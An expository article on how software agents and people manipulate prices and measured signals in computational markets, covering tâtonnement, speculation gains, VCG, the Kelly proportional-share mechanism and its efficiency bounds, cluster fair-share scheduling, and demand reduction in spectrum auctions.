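# How autonomous agents manipulate prices and signals in markets used for coordination

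## Prices as coordination signals and the agent who can move them

A price signal is a price, or a number that works like one, that agents (people, firms or computer programs) use to decide how much of something to consume or supply. Markets and auctions rely on price signals to coordinate agents that have no common plan and know little about one another. When a resource runs short, its price rises, and those who value it least use less of it. Electricity markets, radio spectrum auctions and surge pricing in ride-hailing all work this way, as do many schemes for allocating bandwidth or computing time.

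These arrangements are all vulnerable to an agent that can move the signal it is supposed to react to. Manipulation means acting or reporting so as to shift a signal in one's own favour, rather than responding to it as the design assumes. Manipulation in this sense need not break the law or the rules of the market.

### How a price coordinates

Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century French economist, gave the standard picture of how a coordinating price could form. An auctioneer calls out a price. Each agent reports how much it would buy or sell at that price, the auctioneer adds up the reports, and the price goes up if demand exceeds supply and down if supply exceeds demand. With p(t) for the price in round t and α for a small positive step,

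p(t+1) = p(t) + α × (total demand − total supply).

The rounds of price adjustment stop when supply equals demand. Economists call this process tâtonnement and its end point a competitive equilibrium, in which every agent also has its best choice at the going price.

In a market with one buyer and one seller, suppose the buyer's marginal value (what a little more is worth to it) is 10 − q when it holds q units, and the seller's marginal cost is q. At price p, the buyer asks for 10 − p units and the seller offers p. They learn about each other only through the price, which an auctioneer starts at 2 and adjusts each round by 0.25 times the excess demand. At 2, the buyer asks for 8 units and the seller offers 2, so the excess of 6 raises the price to 3.5. The next two rounds give 4.25 and 4.625, and the price approaches 5, where the buyer asks for 5 units and the seller offers 5.

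Under fairly general conditions this resting point is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In *General Equilibrium Markets as Distributed Computational Systems*, Gjerstad therefore describes a market as a distributed mechanism that in effect solves an optimisation problem no participant knows. In this literature, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns bids or other messages into an allocation and payments.

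### A market built out of programs

Computer scientists in the early 1990s faced a similar problem in getting many program modules, each with its own task and information, to share resources without a central planner. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) proposed solving such problems by setting up an artificial economy and computing its competitive equilibrium. Wellman called the approach market-oriented programming and his system WALRAS.

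In WALRAS, every good has its own auction. Each agent sends each auction a demand curve, which gives the quantity it would take at every possible price of that good, assuming all other prices stay fixed. The auction then posts the price at which the curves balance. The new price makes some bids in other auctions out of date, so agents revise them, and the cycle repeats until no agent needs to change a bid. The process always converges if the goods are gross substitutes, which means that a rise in the price of one good never reduces the demand for another. Wellman also had the agents bid in random order, because agents that all revise at once tend to overcorrect and make prices swing back and forth.

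His test case was a small transport network. Two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo between the same two places, in opposite directions. Each could use a direct link or a detour, both detours ran over one shared link, and the cost per unit on every link rose with traffic. When the shippers split the cost of each link in proportion to use, each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, and the total cost was 1,143, compared with a possible minimum of 1,136. They overused the shared link because they paid its average cost per unit, which is lower than the cost that an extra unit imposes.

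Wellman then added carriers, agents that own the links and supply transport until the marginal cost equals the price. The market now converged on the cheapest plan, coming within 10% after 36 bidding cycles and within 1% after 72. Shippers paid more (1,514), and carriers made a profit of 378, which Wellman returned to the shippers in equal shares.

The saving is well under 1%, and Wellman himself pointed out that an efficient distributed algorithm for the problem already existed. *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world* (Wellman and Wurman, 1998) lists several other reasons for a designer to choose prices. Prices put every resource on one scale, so an agent needs only one number per good instead of a comparison of every possible swap of bundles, and the number of swaps grows exponentially with the number of goods. Prices also allow a complicated exchange among many agents to be split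 into two-party sales for money. Most importantly, prices summarize what all the other agents want and can do, so an agent can decide well without knowing those details. The paper cites a theorem that, for problems without increasing returns or other nonconvexities, no mechanism reaches an efficient allocation with smaller messages.

Ygge and Akkermans, in *Power Load Management as a Computational Market*, simulated a market among electrical loads that settled in few iterations even with about a thousand agents. Ygge (1998), in *Market-Oriented Programming and its Application to Power Load Management*, also applied the market approach to controlling a building's climate. He concluded that the approach has pitfalls but allocates resources naturally and efficiently "when used with care".

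Wellman and Wurman's efficiency claim for agents that act on prices alone applies only if each agent's own effect on the price is negligible. A price taker is an agent that treats the price as fixed, whatever it does. The designer of a computational market can write price-taking agents, but no one can assume that agents will be price takers once outsiders bring their own software.

### What a buyer gains by allowing for its own effect

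The buyer in the example was a price taker. It bought until its marginal value fell to the price, and ended with 5 units at a price of 5 each. The units were worth 37.5 to it and cost 25, so it gained 12.5.

Now suppose that the buyer takes into account that its own purchases raise the price. Economists call such an agent price-anticipating. An extra unit costs it the price of that unit plus a slightly higher price on everything it was going to buy anyway. It therefore stops where

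marginal value = price + quantity × (rise in price per extra unit).

Here that means 10 − q = q + q, or q = 3.33. The buyer pays 3.33 per unit, or 11.11 in total, for units worth 27.78. Its gain is 16.67, a third more than before.

The seller's profit drops from 12.5 to 5.56, a loss of 6.94, while the buyer gains 4.17. The other 2.78 of the seller's loss is the value of trades that would have benefited both sides but did not take place. Total surplus falls from 25 to 22.2. The efficiency loss, the share of the greatest attainable total value that is lost in equilibrium, is 11.1%.

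The buyer can bring this about within Walras's procedure by answering the auctioneer as though its marginal value were 10 − 2q. The rounds proceed as usual and the price settles at 3.33. This sort of manipulation is hard to police, in large part because the auctioneer cannot tell from the reports whether it is dealing with this buyer or one whose marginal value really does fall twice as fast.

Price anticipation wastes value when the price is right to begin with, but it can help when the price is too low. In the earlier example of two shippers who split the cost of a shared link, the average-cost price is too low, and a shipper that allows for the way its own cargo raises that price makes up part of the gap. With Wellman's cost functions, if both shippers do this, each sends 2.5 units over the link and the total cost is 1,137.5, compared with 1,143 for price takers.

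### How much the number of agents helps

Wellman called the price-taking assumption a "serious limitation" of his system and suggested two responses. A designer can model strategic behaviour explicitly with game theory, or can arrange the market so that price taking is close to rational, by splitting agents into smaller ones, letting new agents enter freely and hiding the market's structure from participants. Fredrik Ygge and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm then asked what an agent could gain in such a market through speculation, their term for not taking prices as given.

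Sandholm and Ygge (1997), in *On the Gains and Losses of Speculation in Equilibrium Markets*, gave a method for computing the most that a speculator can gain, a problem familiar from the economics of oligopoly. Because the market has to clear, the other agents' supply and demand at each price determine the quantity left for the speculator. The speculator can therefore choose the combination of price and quantity that gives it the highest utility. Its maximum gain is the difference between that utility and its utility as a price taker. Sandholm and Ygge also constructed demand reports that are guaranteed to bring the market to that price and quantity, and their analysis holds for a wide range of market protocols. In the market they studied, the gain shrank as the number of agents grew.

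The worked example shows the same pattern. Suppose there are n buyers like the one above, and supply grows with n so that the price equals the average quantity ordered. If all the other buyers order 5 units as price takers, a lone speculator gains 12.5/(n(n+2)) more than it would by also ordering 5 units.

If all the buyers speculate, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In this example, each buyer then orders 10n/(2n+1) units, and the efficiency loss is 1/(2n+1)².

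| Buyers | Extra gain of a lone speculator | Efficiency loss when all speculate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.002% |

With ten buyers, the waste has almost disappeared, but the transfer from the seller has shrunk less. Each buyer still ends up about 1.1 better off than under price taking, and the seller loses slightly more than that per buyer. A noticeable amount of money can therefore shift from one side of the market to the other even when little efficiency is lost.

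The economists John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1976 that the most any one trader can gain by departing from price taking in an exchange economy tends to zero as the economy grows. The exceptions are economies in which the equilibrium price jumps in response to a tiny change in demand. "Large" here means that each agent is small relative to the market, so a thousand participants offer little protection against manipulation if one of them controls a third of the supply, or if the market keeps splitting into small local ones.

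### When the speculator misjudges the others

So far we have assumed that the speculator knows exactly how the other agents will respond. Sandholm and Ygge (1999), in *Constructing Speculative Demand Functions in Equilibrium Markets*, studied the more realistic case in which it has to guess. They found that a speculator with biased beliefs about the other agents can suffer "considerable losses" if it uses the textbook strategy for perfect information. They also found, with some numerical support, that it can be fairly easy to construct a demand report that is profitable even when the speculator's estimates are far off.

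The single buyer shows how these two findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose the buyer believes the supply price is p = q. It can act on this belief by ordering exactly 3.33 units at any price or by reporting the whole curve 10 − 2q. If the belief is right, both have the same result. The table shows the buyer's gain when the belief is right and when it is wrong.

| True supply price | Truthful curve, 10 − q | Fixed order of 3.33 | Shaded curve, 10 − 2q |
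|---|---|---|---|
| q (as believed) | 12.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 6 + q (dearer throughout) | 2.0 | −3.3 | 2.7 |
| q/4 (rises more slowly) | 32.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 |

The fixed order leaves the buyer with a loss if supply is more expensive than it expected. Reporting the shaded curve still works better than reporting the true one in that case. It is the best report whatever the starting supply price, as long as the buyer is right about how steeply the price rises. This is a simple instance of a result by Sandholm and Ygge, who proved that, under certain conditions, a speculator can construct its optimal report without knowing how likely the others' possible actions are. If the buyer is wrong about the steepness, as in the last row, it would have done better to report its true curve.

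Hiding the market's structure from the agents, as Wellman suggests a designer should, looks like a weak defence on this evidence, at least against an agent that takes part repeatedly. Ignorance makes speculation riskier, but a speculator needs only a rough idea of how strongly the price reacts to its own orders, and it can get that by varying its orders and watching the price.

All of these results come from mathematical analysis and from programs that maximise a utility function specified in advance. They are not findings about people or about programs that learn.

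### Rules under which honesty pays

If agents gain by misreporting, the obvious remedy is to change the rules until they do not. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the condition formally. Write θ for an agent's true preferences, θ′ for any other report it could make, r for the reports of everyone else, F for the outcome that the mechanism selects and u for the agent's utility. Then

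u(F(θ, r), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, r), θ) for every θ, θ′ and r.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the wider notion of incentive compatibility in 1972. As Sunder (2023) notes, agents have an economic incentive to conceal the very demands they must reveal for Walras's auction to work. Hurwicz showed that the problem extends beyond that auction. In an economy where a few traders exchange goods with one another, no mechanism can be strategy-proof and always efficient while leaving every trader at least as well off as if it had not taken part. Without the last requirement, a rule could give everything to one trader, which would be efficient and give nobody a reason to lie, but no one else would take part.

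Payment rules can partly prevent manipulation when the agents value money in the same simple way and someone outside the group can collect or supply it. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so the agent gains nothing by bidding below its value and only risks winning at a loss by bidding above it.

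William Vickrey described this auction in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the principle over the following twelve years. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, the mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value. Suppose two items are for sale. Ann wants the pair and would pay 10 for it, Bob wants only the first item and would pay 7, and Cem wants only the second and would pay 6. Bob and Cem win, since 7 + 6 is more than 10. Without Bob, both items would go to Ann, for a value of 10. With him, the others get only Cem's 6, so Bob pays the difference, 4. By the same reasoning, Cem pays 10 − 7 = 3. If Bob had reported a value of 5, he would still have won and paid 4, and if he had reported less than 4, he would have lost an item worth 7 to him.

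The seller collects 7 in total, although Ann was willing to pay 10. Low revenue is one drawback of truthfulness. When sellers also have private costs, the buyers' payments may not cover what the sellers are owed. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and its owner values it at 4. VCG charges the buyer 4, which is the value the owner gives up, and pays the owner 10, which is the value the buyer receives, so someone else has to supply the remaining 6. Bidders can also manipulate VCG by bidding under false identities.

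Full strategy-proofness is demanding, and a weaker property may be enough. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish's *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019) proposes that truth-telling need only become approximately optimal as the market grows, for an agent that knows roughly how the others' reports are distributed but cannot predict each one. A uniform-price auction of many identical units, in which all winners pay the same price per unit, meets this standard. A bidder that wants several units can lower the price by asking for fewer, so the auction is not fully strategy-proof, but this influence fades among thousands of bidders and honest bidding becomes approximately optimal. A pay-as-bid auction of the same units does not meet the standard, because each winner pays its own bid and so gains from bidding below its true value however many rivals it has.

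The distinction is useful because it identifies which manipulation will disappear as a market grows. It does not help when the market stays small or the agent stays large.

### Programs that find the advantage by trial

The speculators of Sandholm and Ygge calculate. A program can arrive at the same behaviour without a model of the market, through reinforcement learning, that is, training in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those followed by higher reward. Q-learning is a simple reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and finding itself in situation s′, the program revises its estimate Q(s, a):

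new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q available in s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on future rewards. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

Suppose such a program replaces the single buyer and can order either 5 or 3.33 units in each round, with γ set to zero because no round affects the next. Its estimates drift towards 12.5 for the larger order and 16.67 for the smaller one, and it ends up ordering 3.33. It now behaves like a price-anticipating buyer, though nothing in the program represents a price or its own effect on one, and nobody instructed it to manipulate anything.

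Whether learning leads there in a real market depends on whether the program can detect the extra gain. In the market with a hundred buyers, the gain is about 0.001 on a base of 12.5, which would be too small to detect among ordinary fluctuations. A large agent can detect the difference easily. When several programs learn at the same time, the reward for an action shifts as the others adapt, and there is no general guarantee that the estimates settle, or that they settle on the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

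### Four ways to move a signal

The simplest way for an agent to move a signal is to misstate its own demand or supply, as the buyer does when it reports 10 − 2q. Most of the theory addresses this kind of manipulation, and payment rules such as VCG are designed to remove the incentive for it.

An agent can also use several identities. VCG charges each winner the value that the others lose because it takes part, but if one agent bids under two identities, these payments no longer measure how much the agent's participation reduces value for everyone else. Large-market results don't help either, because a thousand accounts may belong to three owners.

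When a signal comes from a measurement, an agent can also manipulate it by changing the behaviour being measured. If a ride-hailing platform counts the free drivers in a district, a driver can lower the count by switching off the app. If an electricity programme looks at how much a customer used last week, the customer can raise that figure by running its machines harder during the week. The agent need not make any false statement, so a rule that rewards truthful reports does not prevent this. The designer has to consider how much the measured behaviour costs the agent and how much it earns.

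Finally, an agent can influence how other agents respond. It can use a bid to threaten a rival or an order to give other traders a false idea of demand. A pricing program that answers every discount with a deeper one can lead its rivals to stop discounting. Strategy-proofness compares one agent's possible reports while holding everyone else's fixed. Over many rounds, the others can change their reports in response, so an agent may accept a worse result now to influence what they do later.

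## Bandwidth and computing time shared in proportion to bids

An operator can divide a network link or a processor's time into shares of almost any size. To divide it well, the operator would need a curve from each user showing what they gain from every possible share, which is too much to send. In 1997, the British mathematician Frank Kelly proposed that each user send a single number instead.

In the Kelly mechanism, each agent bids money for a share of a network link, pays its bid, and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. If one agent bids 3 and another bids 1, the first pays 3 and receives three quarters of the link. Everyone pays the same price per unit, and the price of the whole link is the total of the bids. Computer scientists have used the same rule to divide processor time, and economists who study charity fundraising know it as a raffle.

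### Why the rule works for price takers

Let U(x) be the value an agent gets from a share x of the link, U′(x) its marginal value, and p the price of the whole link. Assume U is concave, meaning that each extra bit of capacity is worth no more to the agent than the bit before. A price taker, which treats p as fixed, expects a bid of w to buy a share of w/p, so it raises its bid until U′(x) = p. Marginal value is then p for every agent with a positive share and at most p for the rest, so moving capacity from one agent to another can't raise the total value.

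This is Kelly's result. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) gives a short proof of it, then examines how much value is lost when agents realise that their bids move the price.

### What price-anticipating agents bid

Let B be the total of everyone else's bids. An agent that bids w gets a share of w/(w + B), so its gain is

U(w/(w + B)) − w.

At the best bid, a little more money buys exactly its worth in extra capacity:

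U′(x) × B/(w + B)² = 1.

Since B/(w + B) is 1 − x and w + B is the price p, this becomes

U′(x)(1 − x) = p.

An agent bids as though its marginal value were lower by a fraction equal to its share of the link. With 1% of the link, it discounts its marginal value by 1%, and with half the link, by half. Large agents therefore understate their value the most, and some of the capacity they should have had goes to smaller agents.

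Suppose agent A values the link at 2 per unit and agent B at 1 per unit. If both take the price as given, in equilibrium A bids 2 and gets the whole link, for a total value of 2. If both account for how their own bids affect the price p, A's share x satisfies 2(1 − x) = p and B's share y satisfies 1 − y = p. The shares add up to 1, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. The price is 2/3, and the bids are 4/9 and 2/9. Total value is 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, a sixth less than the maximum.

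Bidding this way leaves A 8/9 ahead, whereas as a price taker it paid 2 for something worth 2 to it. B gains 1/9. The operator's revenue falls from 2 to 2/3, and of the 4/3 it loses, 1 goes to the two agents and 1/3 goes to no one.

With two or more agents, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. A lone agent has no best bid, because any positive bid buys the whole link, and a smaller positive bid would also buy it.

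### Why the loss stops at a quarter

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the equilibrium value is at least three quarters of the maximum for any number of agents with concave value curves. They first reduced the problem to agents with a constant value per unit. For any equilibrium, they replaced each agent's curve with a straight line from zero that has the same slope as the curve at the agent's equilibrium share. The bids remain in equilibrium because the equilibrium condition involves only that slope. The replacement cannot raise the ratio of equilibrium value to maximum value.

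With straight lines, the rest takes a few steps. Let the highest value per unit be 1, so that the maximum total is 1, and let the agent with that value have a share x. The price is then 1 − x. Every other agent with a positive share must value the link at no less than the price, so the total value is at least

x + (1 − x)(1 − x) = 1 − x + x².

This expression is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

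The worst case is one agent with a value of 1 per unit and very many small agents with a value of 1/2. Each small agent has almost no effect on the price, and together they bid it up to 1/2. The agent with a value of 1 then stops at half of the link, where 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2. The total value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

In this market, the loss grows with the number of rivals. It is 16.7% with one rival of value 1/2, 23.8% with ten, and 24.9% with a hundred. In the earlier market of identical buyers, the waste shrank as the number of buyers grew because every buyer became small. Here only the rivals become small, while the large agent keeps half of the link.

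The 25% bound also holds for a network in which agents bid separately on each link along several possible routes. An equilibrium may not exist in such a network if an agent faces no other bidders on some link, so Johari and Tsitsiklis amended the rule to let an agent request capacity there without paying.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that values are concave, that agents can pay whatever they wish to bid, and that they know enough about one another's values to reach a Nash equilibrium.

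Users' values are not concave when extra capacity becomes useful only in steps. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) covers any subadditive values, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The guarantee then falls from three quarters of the maximum total value to one half. This result still excludes a video call that is worthless below a minimum rate, because two halves of the required capacity are valuable only together.

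Uncertainty about other agents can reduce total value far more when there are several resources than when there is one. In an example by Christodoulou and colleagues, agent A needs equal capacity on every link, and agent B wants only one link, which is chosen at random. Suppose there are 100 links, A values having all of them at 1, and B values its one link at 1/10. A doesn't know which link B wants, so it would have to bid on all 100 to protect its share of that one. It bids so little on each that B gets 10/11 of the contested link. A is left with 1/11 of that link, and because it needs equal capacity on every link, its value also drops to 1/11. The total value is 2/11, compared with a possible 1. In general, with m links, the maximum total value can be at least √m/2 times the equilibrium value. For a single resource with concave values, the maximum is at most twice the equilibrium value,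 even when values are private.

When bidders have limited budgets, there is no longer any guarantee about total value. Suppose A values the link at 100 per unit but has only 0.01 to spend, and B values it at 1 per unit. If A bids its whole budget, B's best reply is to bid 0.09, which gives B nine tenths of the link and leaves a total value of 10.9 out of a possible 100. No mechanism that relies on payments can reveal how far A's value for the link exceeds its budget.

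*The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2017) therefore uses a different measure, liquid welfare, which caps each agent's value at its budget. By this measure, A's value counts for at most 0.01, and the equilibrium is only about 10% below the best allocation. The paper proves that the best liquid welfare is never more than twice what the Kelly mechanism achieves, and that no mechanism of this general type can guarantee a ratio better than 2 − 1/n for n agents.

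A budget can change which allocation is best without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose two agents each value the link at 1 per unit and split it equally, for a liquid welfare of 1. Now suppose the second agent has a budget of 1/2 and receives a fixed benefit of 1/2 whatever its share. It has no reason to bid differently, so the link is still split equally and liquid welfare is still 1. But the second agent's value, capped at its budget, now reaches 1/2 with no capacity at all, so giving the whole link to the first agent would raise liquid welfare to 3/2. The mechanism cannot distinguish the two situations because the bids are the same in both.

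Liquid welfare is a forgiving standard because it leaves out the poor agent's unmet need. That may suit an operator that sells bandwidth, but not one that allocates computing time to research groups.

### When capacity can grow

A fixed link carries the same traffic however low the bids are, so all the waste comes from giving capacity to the wrong agents. If the operator adds capacity as long as the price covers the extra cost, agents that hold down the price also reduce the amount supplied.

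In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) studied a version of the mechanism in which the operator chooses the total capacity so that the price equals marginal cost and the bids exactly pay for that capacity at that price. They measured surplus, which is the agents' total value minus the cost of supply. If marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a steady or increasing rate, the loss is at most 6 − 4√2, or about 34%, of the greatest possible surplus. They also constructed cases in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

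A single agent is enough to cause a loss in this setting. Suppose it values capacity at 2 per unit, and the marginal cost of the f-th unit is f. The best supply is 2 units, which gives a surplus of 4 − 2 = 2. To get f units the agent has to bid f², so its gain is 2f − f², which is largest at 1 unit. The surplus is then 2 − 1/2 = 1.5, a loss of 25%. On a link with fixed capacity, the same agent would receive all the capacity and no surplus would be lost.

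Johari and colleagues showed that the bound returns to 25% as marginal cost becomes proportional to ever higher powers of capacity. The cost curve then approaches a hard limit, staying flat at first and then rising almost vertically.

### A discount for the larger bidder

Because large agents hold back the most, a designer can try to offset this by giving them a better price. Sanghavi and Hajek (2004), in *Optimal Allocation of a Divisible Good to Strategic Buyers*, kept the rule that each agent pays its bid but changed how bids turn into shares. With two agents, the lower bidder gets

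lower bid / (2 × higher bid)

and the higher bidder gets the rest.

In the example with values of 2 and 1 per unit, the equilibrium bids are 1/2 and 1/4. A receives three quarters of the link and B one quarter, for a total value of 1.75 instead of 1.67. This is the rule's worst case with two agents, so it always delivers at least 7/8 of the maximum value, compared with about 0.828 for the Kelly mechanism. Sanghavi and Hajek also proved that no symmetric, smooth rule can guarantee more than 7/8 if agents pay their bids and multiplying all bids by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

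For three agents, an extension of the rule guarantees 0.8737. Calculations suggest, but do not prove, that the figure never falls below 0.8735 with more agents.

The improvement requires giving up the uniform price. In the example, A pays 2/3 per unit and B pays 1, which is B's full value for each unit. An operator might find it hard to defend a tariff under which the smallest users pay the most per unit. The rule also does worse than Kelly's when agents have budgets. Caragiannis and Voudouris found that the best possible liquid welfare can then be three times what the rule achieves. They designed another pay-your-bid rule, for exactly two agents with budgets, that has a ratio of 1.79.

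### Full efficiency from one number

The VCG rule would remove the incentive to shade bids, but it requires every agent to report its entire value curve. Several researchers independently found that one number from each agent can be enough with the right payments.

The most direct way to restore efficiency is to keep Kelly's proportional shares but charge something other than the bid. Maheswaran and Başar proposed a family of such payments. In the simplest, an agent that bids w against a total of B from the others pays B × ln(1 + w/B). A small increase in the bid then raises the payment by 1 − x times as much, where x is the agent's share of the link. This cancels the factor 1 − x that made a price-anticipating agent shade its bid. The agent now bids until U′(x) equals the total bids, as a price taker would, so the equilibrium is efficient. Unit prices again depend on size. An agent with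 half of the link pays about 0.69 of the total bids per unit of capacity, while an agent with a tenth pays about 0.95.

Johari and Tsitsiklis, and separately Yang and Hajek, adapted VCG. Each agent sends a number θ, and the mechanism treats the agent's value for a share x as θ × f(x), where f is a concave curve fixed in advance. It applies the VCG rule to these stand-in values. An agent can't describe its whole value curve with one number, but it can choose θ so that the stand-in has the same slope as its true curve at the share it receives, and only that slope matters for efficiency.

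Caragiannis and Voudouris describe these mechanisms as fully efficient in equilibrium, but *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) points out that the one-number version of VCG also has equilibria with arbitrarily low value. The second claim is the safer guide for a designer. Suppose f(x) = √x, and one agent values capacity at 1 per unit but reports θ = 1,000, while another values it at 2 per unit but reports zero. The second agent would have to pay at least 500x for a share x worth only 2x to it, so it stays out. The first agent gets the whole link and pays nothing, because the other agent has reported no value for it to displace. Neither can gain by changing its report. If the excluded agent's value were 100 per unit, a large enough θ would still keep it out, and the outcome would waste 99% of the possible value.

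### One price for everyone, with sharper competition

Caragiannis and colleagues looked for a mechanism that keeps one number per agent and one price per unit but loses less than Kelly's. In theirs, the operator picks a parameter α between 0 and 1, and an agent's share is proportional to its bid raised to the power 1/α. The price per unit is

(sum over all agents of bid^(1/α))^α,

and each agent pays this price times its share. At α = 1 this is the Kelly mechanism. As α falls, a slightly higher bid wins a much larger share, so an agent that shades its bid gives up more capacity.

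The equilibrium condition changes from U′(x)(1 − x) = p to

U′(x)(1 − x)/(1 − (1 − α)x) = p.

An agent with half of the link bids as if its marginal value were only 50% of the true figure under Kelly's rule, but 80% when α = 1/4. The mechanism guarantees at least (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² of the maximum value, and some cases yield exactly that fraction. The table applies the rule to the two agents with values of 2 and 1 per unit, whose maximum total is 2.

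| α | Guaranteed fraction of the maximum | Total value in the example | Revenue in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 75.0% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 88.9% | 1.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 1.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 1.99 | 1.00 |

VCG would collect 1 in this example, so the operator gives up little revenue when α is low. For agents with a constant value per unit, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the operator's revenue is at least 1/(1 + α) times VCG's.

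These results again assume concave values, a single resource and a Nash equilibrium among agents without budgets. Caragiannis and colleagues leave budgets as an open question, and results for the Sanghavi-Hajek rule suggest that an improvement over Kelly may not hold when agents have budgets.

The operator also can't set α to zero, because the mechanism would become a first-price auction in which the highest bidders share the link equally. Caragiannis and colleagues state that, with n agents, the maximum value can then be n/2 times the equilibrium value. In their example, two agents each bid 1 and get half of the link, although a much smaller share would have satisfied each of them. This is an equilibrium if every winner pays its whole bid. If winners pay per unit, as in the rest of the framework, a third agent could gain by matching the bid, because it would pay 1/3 for a third of the link,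 which is worth 1 to it.

The same paper includes tests of simple learning programs that used Hedge, an algorithm that gradually favours the bids that would have done best in earlier rounds. With five agents, the programs came close to a state where none could gain by changing its bid. When all agents drew their values from the same range, α made little difference to total value. When one agent had a value of at least 0.9 and nine others had values of at most 0.1, average total value was 0.504 under Kelly's rule and 0.922 at α = 0.1.

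The gap probably overstates the advantage of low α. Any equilibrium of the Kelly mechanism in that setting would give at least three quarters of 0.9, or 0.675, so the Kelly bidders cannot have been playing an equilibrium on average. They could bid only in steps of 0.01, which is coarse for agents whose best bids are below 0.01, and they may not have finished learning.

Some operators may prefer a modest, predictable loss to a more delicate rule. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, designed an alternative of this kind that is practical in large networks, is fully efficient for price takers, and limits the loss when agents anticipate how their bids affect prices.

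### Computing clusters that share without prices

Many organisations share a computing cluster among their own staff without charging anyone. They allocate machines using a usage figure or a count of free slots, and people have found ways to manipulate those signals too.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes two cases of users gaming the rules for sharing computers. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users responded by adding infinite loops to their code, which raised the measured utilisation without doing any useful work. At Yahoo, a cluster had separate slots for the two stages of its data-processing jobs, map and reduce. One user noticed that map slots were scarce and rewrote his jobs to do the map work inside long reduce stages. These anecdotes are the only evidence about people in this section,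 and they come with no estimate of how common the behaviour was or how much harm it did. The efficiency bounds are mathematical results about agents that maximise their own gain.

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule that makes such padding useless. Each user states how much of each resource, such as processors and memory, one of its tasks needs. The scheduler calculates the user's share of each resource, and the largest of these is the user's "dominant share". It then assigns tasks to keep the users' dominant shares equal until some resource runs out.

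In one example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A runs three tasks and B runs two, so A holds 12 of the 18 GB and B holds 6 of the 9 processors. Both have a dominant share of two thirds.

If A inflates its demand by claiming that each task needs 2 processors, the processors run out sooner, and the scheduler stops when A has enough for only 2.25 tasks. The rule counts everything a user requests against that user's allowance, so inflated requests use it up. A user that requests too little doesn't get enough to run its tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the rule is strategy-proof for users whose tasks need resources in fixed proportions. The rule doesn't stop one person from collecting two allowances under two accounts.

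Without prices, the scheduler also has no information about how much each task is worth. If A's tasks were worth 10 each and B's were worth 1 each, the equal split would produce a total value of 32, while four tasks for A and one for B would fit on the same machines and produce 41.

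## Spectrum auctions: bidding for less and signalling through bids

Governments sell mobile operators the right to use radio frequencies, usually by auctioning many similar licences at once. A large operator wants several, and each extra licence it bids for can raise the price of the others it wins. It therefore has the same reason to hold back as a large agent in the Kelly mechanism. Licences come in whole units, so it holds back by bidding on fewer of them, which economists call demand reduction.

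### Asking for one unit instead of two

In a uniform-price auction, each bidder names a price for each unit it wants and the highest bids win. In one common version, all winners pay the highest losing bid. Suppose two units are for sale. Bidder A values each at 10, and bidder B wants only one, which it values at 8. If both bid truthfully, the bids are 10, 10 and 8. A wins both units, pays 8 for each, and gains 4.

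If A bids for only one unit, A and B win one each. There is no losing bid, so the price is zero and A gains 10. Total value falls from 20 to 18, and the seller collects nothing instead of 16. With a minimum price of r, A gains 10 − r by bidding for one unit, which is still more than the 4 it gains by winning both as long as r is below 6. The seller could set a higher minimum, but if it is too high, the seller risks selling nothing.

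A in this example knows B's value, but demand reduction doesn't depend on that. Suppose a bidder values each of two units at v. Its one rival also wants two, and the rival's value per unit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The rival bids that value for one unit and zero for the other. If the bidder slightly raises b, its bid for a second unit, its expected gain changes in proportion to

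(v − b)/100 − (100 − b)/100 = (v − 100)/100.

The first term is the profit on a second unit, weighted by the chance that raising the bid wins it. The second is the chance that the rival's bid is above b, in which case b sets the price of the bidder's first unit. The result is negative for every v below 100, so the best second bid is zero. The rival also bids zero for a second unit, so each wins one unit for nothing. Together the units are worth 100 to their winners on average, compared with 133 if both went to the bidder with the higher value.

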